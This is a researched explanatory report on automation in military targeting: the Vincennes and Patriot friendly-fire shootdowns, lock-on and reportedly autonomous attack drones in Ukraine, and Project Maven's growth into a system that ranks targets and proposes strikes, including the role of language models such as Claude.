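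The inquiry also found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone. Aegis worked as designed, as the inquiry concluded, but the design was flawed because the system changed a track number without notifying anyone and did not show altitude on the large displays. Crowe recommended showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

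The second point complicates the use of the *Vincennes* as an example of people trusting machines too much. The recorded data were right, but the crew trusted one another's spoken reports instead. Carlson, however, did trust a machine, one on another ship whose screens he could not see.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 Iraq War, the Patriot ground-based missile system was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The software classified targets, and the crew had to decide whether to act on the result.

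Late on March 22, a British Tornado with a crew of two was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot software identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent toward the base.

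The crew of a nearby battery saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The target was actually an aircraft, and both airmen aboard died instantly.

The software had already counted the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a missile, so the IFF query was hardly a separate check, though it probably felt like one. The lack of a reply was also weak evidence, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, like a missile, does not reply. The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The jet might still have replied to an older, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into the battery's equipment.

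The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly.

The board also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, which is close to training them in automation bias. Their training focused on recognizing generic threats, with too little on the specific threats from Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

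Nobody in the battery had broken the rules, but the board criticized those rules for failing to protect friendly aircraft. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, crew training, the Tornado's faulty IFF and the planning of flight routes. Responsibility was therefore spread over the people who set the criteria, wrote the rules, trained the crew and planned the routes, none of whom had been at the screen.

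The second jet was a US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that its pilot, Nathan White, was killed while returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both losses. Its public summary indicates that the system had classified one jet as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile. The board's full report is classified, and the summary does not describe what the people who shot White down saw or how long they had.

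In a third case, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy one. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first.

The board still considered Patriot a substantial success as a missile defense. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights during the same period. The board put the ratio at about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

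Real targets were rare, like the missile launchers among ordinary vehicles. If the software misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms in addition to its alerts for the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its alerts would be wrong. The actual risk was probably harder to limit, because there were around 60 batteries and several could track the same aircraft.

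The Defense Science Board identified three main weaknesses. The encrypted IFF system had performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Air defense systems also shared information poorly, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

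### How much is left for the operator

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined 28 air defense systems from around the world, along with well-known failures, and see these accidents as part of a longer trend. In a summary of the work, Bode argues that decades of developing, testing and using such systems have "incrementally diminished" meaningful human control in specific situations. Because the change comes in small steps, no government has to decide openly that the operator should do less. Existing crew practice then becomes a precedent for how much human control over other weapons is enough.

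In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament, Watts gives the example of Phalanx, a short-range gun that protects ships from missiles. In its automatic mode, it can detect, track and attack an incoming missile without immediate human supervision.

The Tornado case fits the argument well. The crew approved the launch, so a human was formally in the loop, but the symbol they were judging already contained the software's conclusion, and they had a minute and no good way to check it. The *Vincennes* case fits less well, since the ship's crew made the identification and could have corrected it from their own consoles. The two cases involved different weapons with different jobs, so they don't show a steady decline from 1988 to 2003. The Defense Science Board's call for more operator control also suggests that militaries can reverse the trend if they want to.

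Defenders of automation reply that incoming missiles leave no time for slower decisions. If a radar first detects a missile 24 kilometers away, flying at 300 meters per second, the crew has 80 seconds before it hits. At three times that speed, they have about 27 seconds. The interceptor needs some of that time to reach the missile. Several missiles at once would make it harder for a person to approve each shot. Despite its criticism, the Defense Science Board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design.

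This is a strong argument for automating the response to missiles, but a much weaker defense of what happened to the Tornado. The aircraft was no threat to the battery, and the crew had to decide within a minute only because of the software's label. Saying they had no time to check the label assumes it was right, when checking it was the main useful thing they could have done.

More time would not always have been enough, though. Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. While he waited, he received the false reports that the aircraft was diving. He needed someone to check its altitude, which would have taken a few seconds.

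Many of the two boards' proposals would take effect before an emergency starts. They include safe return corridors for aircraft, better links between batteries and closer coordination between flight planners and air defense staff. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry added an IFF check for every aircraft after takeoff. None of these would slow the response to a real missile. The British board also favored narrower classification criteria, which are a harder choice because software that recognized only the missiles Iraq was believed to own might have missed one that nobody knew it had.

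## Drones in Ukraine that lock on to a target and follow it

Ukrainian and Russian forces both use small attack drones that can follow a target by camera during the last part of the flight, without a pilot's help. Usually a person picks the target and the software steers the drone toward it. Both sides have also tested drones that reportedly pick targets themselves. According to Ukrainian investigators, one of these killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026.

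### Why jamming led to camera tracking

A first-person-view (FPV) drone sends live video to a pilot, who steers it into the target by radio. A jammer drowns out the radio link with noise, so the pilot can neither see nor steer. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) explains that Ukraine turned to "machine vision" because drones were losing their signal before reaching their targets. The software stores an image of the target and steers toward whatever matches it, so the drone can finish the attack without the pilot. Russia began using the technique on its Lancet-3 drone in the second half of 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024.

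Drones that lock on to a target spread slowly at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Trench Art, a publication on the war, dates large-scale use of the technology to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range drones.

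Camera tracking doesn't help a pilot who loses the link before choosing a target. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of one Ukrainian manufacturer said in summer 2024 that Russia had placed its jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard for pilots to stay connected to their drones after launch.

A much simpler answer to jamming is also in use: the drone trails a fiber-optic cable that carries the video and commands, so the pilot can keep steering until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A cable is less practical over long distances. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, describes strike drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometers that home in on targets semi-autonomously. Analysts counted 130 strikes at such ranges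 on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026.

### From the pilot's choice to the impact

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test that reporters watched in a field outside Kyiv in October 2026. The drone came from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. Dozens of military units use the company's autonomous model. A pilot flew the drone with a control stick and used his monitor to select a target, an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash showed that the software had locked on. The pilot let go of the stick, and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car.

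Like a radar tracker, the software repeatedly predicts the target's position, measures it and corrects the prediction, but it takes its measurements from a video image. The company trained its neural network on hours of combat footage to recognize vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The network recognizes only the type of object, so the pilot still has to judge whether a car belongs to a soldier or a villager.

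The company's software takes over for the last 500 meters, but other systems lock on from farther away. CSIS reports that recognition range has grown from 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat, and up to two in the best conditions. At 25 meters per second, a drone covers 500 meters in 20 seconds and two kilometers in 80. The pilot can watch and retake control while the link holds, but the drone carries on if jamming cuts it. An analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment says in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can keep going without a link.

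A pilot who locks on early also sees the target in less detail. Suppose the camera has a 90° field of view and its picture is 1,280 pixels wide. At 500 meters the picture spans one kilometer, so a car 4.5 meters long covers only about 6 pixels. At 100 meters it covers about 29. A developer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognize targets at 500 meters. CSIS gives a longer average range, perhaps because cameras differ. Locking on early protects the attack from jamming, but the pilot must choose the target from a less detailed picture and may then go longer without control of the drone.

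### Drones said to choose targets themselves

The best-documented case is the Zaporizhzhia strike. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation of it. The Russian Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. They said the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, and that they could read which kinds of targets its software had been trained to attack.

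The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering. They don't show that the software picked a target, because a drone without an antenna could fly to stored coordinates. The evidence that it did is the code, which the public knows only from the Ukrainian experts' description. Reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed which model they were, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

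*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) calls the drone "fully autonomous", which fits its final approach better than the whole attack. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had directed the drone to a specific gas station, where its software was to find propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. On this account, the software did not mistake people for tanks. The operators bear the most obvious responsibility for the deaths, whatever the software did in the last few seconds, because they sent an explosive to a place where civilians buy fuel.

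Three days earlier, Zakharchenko (2026) had warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that these drones might evade conventional drone detectors. Many detectors work by picking up radio signals, so people on the ground may get no warning of a drone that flies without a radio link.

There is less evidence about another Russian drone. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described drones that flew in groups of up to six and reportedly selected targets without an operator's approval. The Institute for the Study of War relayed the account but judged that neither side was yet using such AI at scale. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a drone said to select its own targets, in October 2025.

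Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine had tested, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, a drone that chooses targets without a radio connection, but had not mass-produced it (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Fedorov was in a good position to know, though the interview does not record what the drone hit.

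There is much less support for a claim that the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy made in June 2026. He said that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front two years earlier in a "Terminator mode" that killed Russian soldiers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* adds that, by Kokhanovskyy's account, the drones searched a defined area and sent back no video. The people who launched them therefore could not have learned from the drones whom they had hit. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and rightly treats it as unconfirmed, since the story comes from one man in the drone business.

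Some descriptions don't make clear whether the pilot or the drone chooses the target. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that the Bumblebee, a drone that a Ukrainian brigade uses, can distinguish a target, lock on and strike "with a pilot or without". That could mean the drone finishes an attack that a pilot began, or that it also chooses the target.

### How often the drones succeed

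CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. The average number of drones needed for one success is 1 divided by the success rate, so it falls from about 7 at a 15% success rate to 1.3 at 75%. This roughly matches the report's statement that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. "Success" is defined loosely here, because Ukrainian forces expected the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a particular point on the target.

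Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, gives a smaller improvement, from 30–50% to around 80%. The two starting points differ so much that they probably describe different drones or different amounts of jamming. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that an unnamed Ukrainian official gave very similar figures in 2024, but the 80% was then a prediction. Kirichenko's figure may confirm that prediction or merely repeat it.

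In March 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. His figure is a share of targets, while the 80% hit rate given by others is a share of attacks, so both can be true. For example, if the software can lock on to 45 of 100 targets and 80% of those attacks succeed, it hits 36. A pilot has to attack the other 55 by hand or leave them alone.

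CSIS is inconsistent about camouflage. It says in its summary that AI software counters camouflage and decoys that fool the human eye, but later lists camouflaged and fast-moving targets among the problems that slow deployment. Matviyuk's experience supports the later passage. He thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives against targets that nobody has hidden.

Pilots' opinions vary too. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, one pilot who struck what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometers away said he could not have reached it without AI guidance. Another told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "still raw" and handled vehicles on uneven ground badly. Both could be right, because a distant tank that stays still is easier to track than a truck bouncing across a field.

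### How a lock goes wrong

Combat footage published in January 2024 showed a Lancet-3 lock on to an armored vehicle, then turn away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War does not give the cause, but a simple tracker could make this mistake. Suppose the tracker scores how well each part of the picture matches a stored image of the target, and a truck in clear view scores 0.90. Dust then hides half of the truck, and its score drops to 0.60. A heap of scrap beside it scores 0.65, so software that follows the best match will switch to the scrap.

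The tracker may also stop showing any sign of the error. A truck looks different as it turns and as the drone gets closer, so many trackers keep updating the stored image. If each new frame replaced 10% of that image, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the original would remain after 20 frames, which take less than a second at 30 frames per second. By then the stored image mostly shows scrap, so the scrap matches it very well.

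If a truck drives behind trees and stops there, the lock can pass to a different truck near where the software predicted the first would reappear. The same data association error can swap two aircraft on a radar screen, but here the drone is already flying toward one of the trucks.

The most serious error can happen even when the drone tracks its target perfectly, because circumstances may change after it locks on. In the 20 seconds that a drone needs to cover 500 meters, a truck moving at 10 meters per second travels 200 meters, which may take it from an empty road into a village. A bus may pull up beside it, or its crew may climb out and surrender. The software matches the image of a truck and does not react to these changes. A pilot watching the video might turn the drone away, but cannot do so if the link is lost.

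### Whether choosing at the start is enough

Drone makers argue that a person remains in control because a person picks the target. Matviyuk said that, to protect civilians, drones strike only after an operator commands it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that his drones are "just sort of calculators" and no more likely to rebel than a warehouse of artillery shells.

Nobody can recall a shell either, yet armies have long treated the decision to fire it as human control. US policy likewise classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it pursues a target that an operator has selected. But a gunner chooses where to fire and can consider who is there, whereas once a drone pilot locks on to a truck, the truck's driver determines where the explosion happens. This makes little difference if the drone follows the truck for a few seconds on an open road, but it matters far more if the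 pursuit lasts 80 seconds near a town.

Critics also doubt that pilots will keep choosing the target. Smith argued in March 2026 that semi-autonomous drones were closer to fully autonomous ones than most policymakers wanted to admit, since they could already navigate, keep going under jamming and complete a strike. Azhnyuk himself told BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a soldier will eventually press a button in a smartphone app and the drone will find the target itself. His company's assurance that humans select the target therefore applies only to its present drones.

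Fedorov defends going further by arguing that robots should fight wherever possible so that soldiers survive. According to Kramer, this puts him at odds with the Red Cross, which wants people to interpret the laws on who may be killed. Saving soldiers is a very good reason to use drones, especially for a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy. It is a weaker reason to remove the pilot's choice, because a pilot who controls a drone by radio or cable is already away from the fighting. The case for removing that choice is stronger where the distance is too great for a cable and jamming cuts the radio before anyone can see a target, but in those conditions nobody can check what the software has found.

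An article in Small Wars Journal raises the question of whether the programmer, the commander or the government is responsible when no person confirms the target. With a lock-on drone, the pilot can at least be held responsible for choosing the target. If the lock slips to another vehicle, responsibility shifts toward the people who tested the tracker and the commanders who decided how early to let pilots use it.

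Designers could make the drone break off when the match suddenly worsens. This might have stopped the Lancet from hitting debris, but the drone would also abandon some attacks on real targets behind dust or netting, and it would still not detect a bus beside a truck it was tracking perfectly. Commanders could reduce that danger by forbidding early locks near homes and roads that civilians use, but they would then lose some drones to jamming.

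## Project Maven, from labeling drone video to proposing strikes

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone video. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, now combines intelligence from many sources on one map, ranks possible targets, suggests what should strike each one, and helps draft courses of action. US forces used it in the 2026 war on Iran, and NATO and Poland have bought it.

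People often use "Maven" for both Project Maven and the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the project is a government program that also develops automatic target recognition. The system is the platform that displays the resulting detections alongside other data.

### Labeling drone video

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, wanted software to screen it first. Much of what the public knows about his project, Maven, comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews that book. The program's budget is classified, and reporters cannot obtain its records through freedom of information requests.

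For a first demonstration, a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, approved the project in April 2017 and wanted it in the field by the end of the year. The team sent its software to special operations forces in Somalia, who found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later got some use out of it. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Still, more than half of its detections were wrong.

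Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a much better figure, about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. The two figures may describe different versions of the software or measure different things, since software can find 80% of the vehicles in a video even when most of its alerts are wrong.

The labels were also crude. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson describes an early case in which Microsoft, one of the suppliers, gave up on finer categories and settled for "people" and "vehicles". Some objects covered as few as three pixels. Experienced drone screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, but the software could not. The project's goal had been to distinguish men, women and children. The label "person" does not show whether someone is a lawful target.

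Google was an early supplier. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work, and the company decided not to renew its contract. It also promised not to use AI for weapons, a promise it dropped less than seven years later. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms continued to support Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

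### From a viewing aid to a targeting platform

At first, users saw Maven's detections in the program they already used to watch drone video. In 2018 Cukor began working with several organizations on a single platform for the video, the detections and other data. Palantir, a data analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan, largely won out, and its prototype became the Maven Smart System. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys quickly to crises, began testing the platform for targeting. Maven also began training models on satellite images.

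After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukraine. It called them "points of interest" because the United States did not want to look like a participant in the war. It shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day. Manson told Democracy Now! that in one case the Ukrainians hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans reported it.

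A person still approved the software's detections, but not always with much thought. One officer described the work to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept," which suggests that approval had become a habit. That is more worrying than the pace, because even on the busiest day the corps passed on an average of one location every five and a half minutes, slow enough for a team to check each one properly.

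In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year, $480 million contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). NATO also bought the system in March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command used the system by March 2026.

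The number of users is less clear. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000, based on the 20,000 reported in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Manson put the number at more than 25,000 accounts at the end of March 2026. Her figure seems more reliable because the CSIS estimate depends on a seller's claim about its own growth.

In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September, which would give it stable funding. In August, *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (DefenseScoop, 2026) cited sources who said the department had disclosed little evidence of progress beyond "fragmented deployments". The system has still kept spreading. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a new license covers the whole Marine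 Corps, where about 5,500 people had used the system in a single month that summer.

The Pentagon is also extending Maven to supply, readiness and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). One reason is that the war on Iran showed the need for a better way to plan operations around a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. The best weapon for today's target may be one that the military needs to conserve for later.

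Poland, the latest buyer, signed on November 27, 2026 and will call the system Saturn (Jones, 2026, *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool*). *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (2026) puts the price at about $300 million for five years and reports that the software will generate "possible action options". Maven did not offer such options in 2017.

### From a detection to a proposed strike

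*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Computer vision software marks a possible target in satellite or drone imagery with a yellow box. The user selects it and, with a few clicks, turns it into a detection and moves it into a workflow. The system then lists aircraft or other assets that could strike the target, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. After choosing one, the user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Stanley said staff had previously moved detections by hand among eight or nine systems.

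Officials have shown more of the screens than of the calculations behind them.

| Function | What officials have said or shown | What comes from other accounts or remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Combine sources | Stanley showed several data feeds on one map | Manson reports 179 sources at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, in 2024 |
| Nominate and rank targets | Stanley turned an object in an image into a detection | Klare reports lists ranked by strategic importance; the scoring is secret |
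| Match targets with weapons | Stanley described choosing the "best asset" for a target | CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks assets; its weights are secret |
| Draft courses of action | Stanley showed several proposals, from which staff select one | Palantir's demonstrations suggest that language models help; how often staff reject the drafts is unknown |

The first function saves the most drudgery. Cukor said that before such software, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. If the software frees most of the time spent gathering data, analysts could examine each target more carefully or process more targets. The military has mostly advertised that they can process more targets.

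Matching aircraft to targets is hard because an aircraft sent to one target is not available for another. Suppose jet A can reach the first target in 8 minutes and the second in 10, while jet B needs 12 minutes for the first and 30 for the second. If staff send jet A, the nearest, to the first target, the strikes come after 8 and 30 minutes. If they send jet B there instead, the strikes come after 12 and 10. Software can compare thousands of such combinations quickly, a real advantage over staff working from printouts. But the calculation doesn't check whether the targets are correct, so it would still assign a jet to a farm that had been wrongly listed as a target.

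People still make several of the decisions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the system's development, describes staff narrowing potential targets to the lawful ones and sending each request up the chain of command. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reports that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets. By these accounts, Maven is a decision-support system. But General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, readily agreed with Manson that it was a weapons system, adding that "all this stuff will become automated".

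A former senior defense official complained to DefenseScoop that Stanley's demonstration was an "extended Palantir commercial" that led viewers to conclude that AI was running the war on Iran. "It isn't," the official said. That correction is fair, but it is hard to judge how much of the work people do because the Pentagon declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about the system, citing operational security.

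### The part that Claude played

In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. According to CSIS, Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models there, and Claude then powered Maven's language features. Unlike image recognition software, which finds objects in pictures, a language model works mainly with text. Palantir's tools let users ask questions about documents they upload and build assistants with access to military information. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping and satellite intelligence agency, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, and can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections.

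Some accounts give Claude a larger role. Klare writes that adding it gave users "enhanced targeting options", and that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by category and rank them. Defense One disputes that a chatbot was choosing targets. It notes that Maven was combining data and assessing strike damage before it had any language model, so Claude looks like an add-on. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it argues that Claude helped coordinate Maven's other models and modules, much like a sophisticated interface, and did not directly recommend targets.

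Defense One is probably right that Claude did not spot the launchers in satellite images. But the fact that Maven once worked without Claude does not show what Claude did in 2026. An interface can also influence the choice of target. If an analyst asks for a summary of forty reports on a barracks and the model omits the one saying that the soldiers have moved away, the analyst has worse information for the decision, even though the model recommended nothing.

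Maven's users process too much text to reread it all and check the model's interpretation. Stanley said in June 2026 that users on the top-secret network process nearly two billion tokens (fragments of words) a day, or up to 6 million pages. Spread over 25,000 accounts, that would be up to 240 pages per account every day.

Stanley gave the figure in a court filing, where he credited a different model. According to C4ISRNet's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), he said that Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, had helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war. He did not explain what Grok had done. The filing supported a government motion to dismiss a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies xAI's data centers, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance. Other officials credit Maven as a whole with the same strikes. The public record does not show how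 much any single model contributed.

Officials replaced Claude with other models in Maven after the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about limits on its use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in September that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon as a whole had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* had predicted that retraining the people who relied on Claude would take much longer than removing it.

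Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster", but neither remark is about accuracy. Different language models make different mistakes, so what users learned about when to distrust Claude may not apply to its replacements.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are 60% for the software and 84% for human analysts. They date from 2024, two years before the war on Iran. The task was to identify a tank in various types of imagery, according to a Bloomberg report repeated by Nordot. In snow, the software's accuracy fell to 30%.

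These summaries of the test leave out the number of images and how often the software labeled other objects as tanks, so they do not show what share of its alerts were right. The figures also cover only recognition. Software that recognizes targets well could still rank them poorly, and there seem to be no published tests of Maven's rankings, weapon matches or proposed courses of action.

No one seems to have published a newer comparison either, though the software has very likely improved since then. CSIS reports that the system's overall performance has risen dramatically "by all accounts", but gives no new accuracy rate. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed the algorithms getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to fix them. The developers released new versions in 90-day cycles, so a figure from 2024 may describe software that nobody uses any more. In his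 order, Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" for the program, and publishing even a few results would settle much of the argument.

The software can still be useful even if it scores lower than a human. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365). Realistically, if software that recognizes 60% of tanks doesn't check most of those images, nobody will.

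Analysts who check only what the software flags find fewer tanks than they would by looking at every image. Suppose there are 100 tanks and the software flags 60. If analysts correctly identify 84% of those, and their errors are unrelated to the software's, they confirm about 50. They would have found 84 by looking at every image. Checking only the flagged images removes many false alarms, but it cannot recover the 40 tanks the software missed.

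### Twenty people and two thousand

The claim that Maven lets a small team do the work of a very large one comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps began in late 2020. In the first exercise, soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Later exercises covered the whole process up to firing live rounds at practice targets. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance reports that the time to pass on targeting data fell from 12 hours in 2020 to under a minute.

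Probasco's team watched one of the exercises and interviewed people involved in them between June 2023 and February 2024. Probasco concludes that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

This is impressive, but the exercise was easier than a war because the practice targets really were targets and the software's developers took part. The measure of success was efficient targeting, not avoiding civilian deaths. Probasco left out operational details because US forces still use the system, so outsiders cannot tell which of the 2,000 people's tasks the software took over and which the smaller cell may have dropped.

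Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 people worked alone and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to agree on each decision, each pair would have 36 seconds. That may be enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm, but it is very little time to find out what a building is used for.

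Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made the bolder claim that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the war on Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. That is a gain of well over a thousandfold per person. In the same interview, he described service members as "50 times more productive than the adversary". The two figures compare different things, but numbers this loose are better treated as advertising than as measurements.

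### How an outdated record can come first

Maven's ranking formula is secret, but an invented one can show how an outdated record might reach the top of a list. Suppose software scores each site like this:

score = importance × confidence in the label × confidence in the location

It then ranks three candidates.

| Site | Evidence | Importance | Label | Location | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
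| Barracks | Database entry, 12 years old | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Missile launcher | Drone video from this morning | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mobile radar | Signals from two hours ago | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The barracks ranks first although it is the least important of the three. Its location is certain because buildings do not move, and its label is unambiguous because an analyst once entered "barracks" in the database. But the soldiers left ten years ago, and the building is now a clinic. The score does not account for the record's age. A similarly outdated record seems to have preceded the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

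The fresh evidence ranks below the database entry partly because its score is reduced for uncertainty. The launcher may have driven off since morning, so its location counts for less, just as tracking software gives less weight to the last known position of an aircraft that radar has lost. A database entry stays at 1.00 until somebody changes it.

Designers could add the record's age to the formula. If 5% of such buildings change use each year, the chance that a 12-year-old entry is still right is 0.95¹², or about 54%. The barracks' score would then fall from 0.80 to 0.43, putting it last. This helps if the commander can strike only one or two sites, but the clinic is still on the list if there are enough aircraft for all three.

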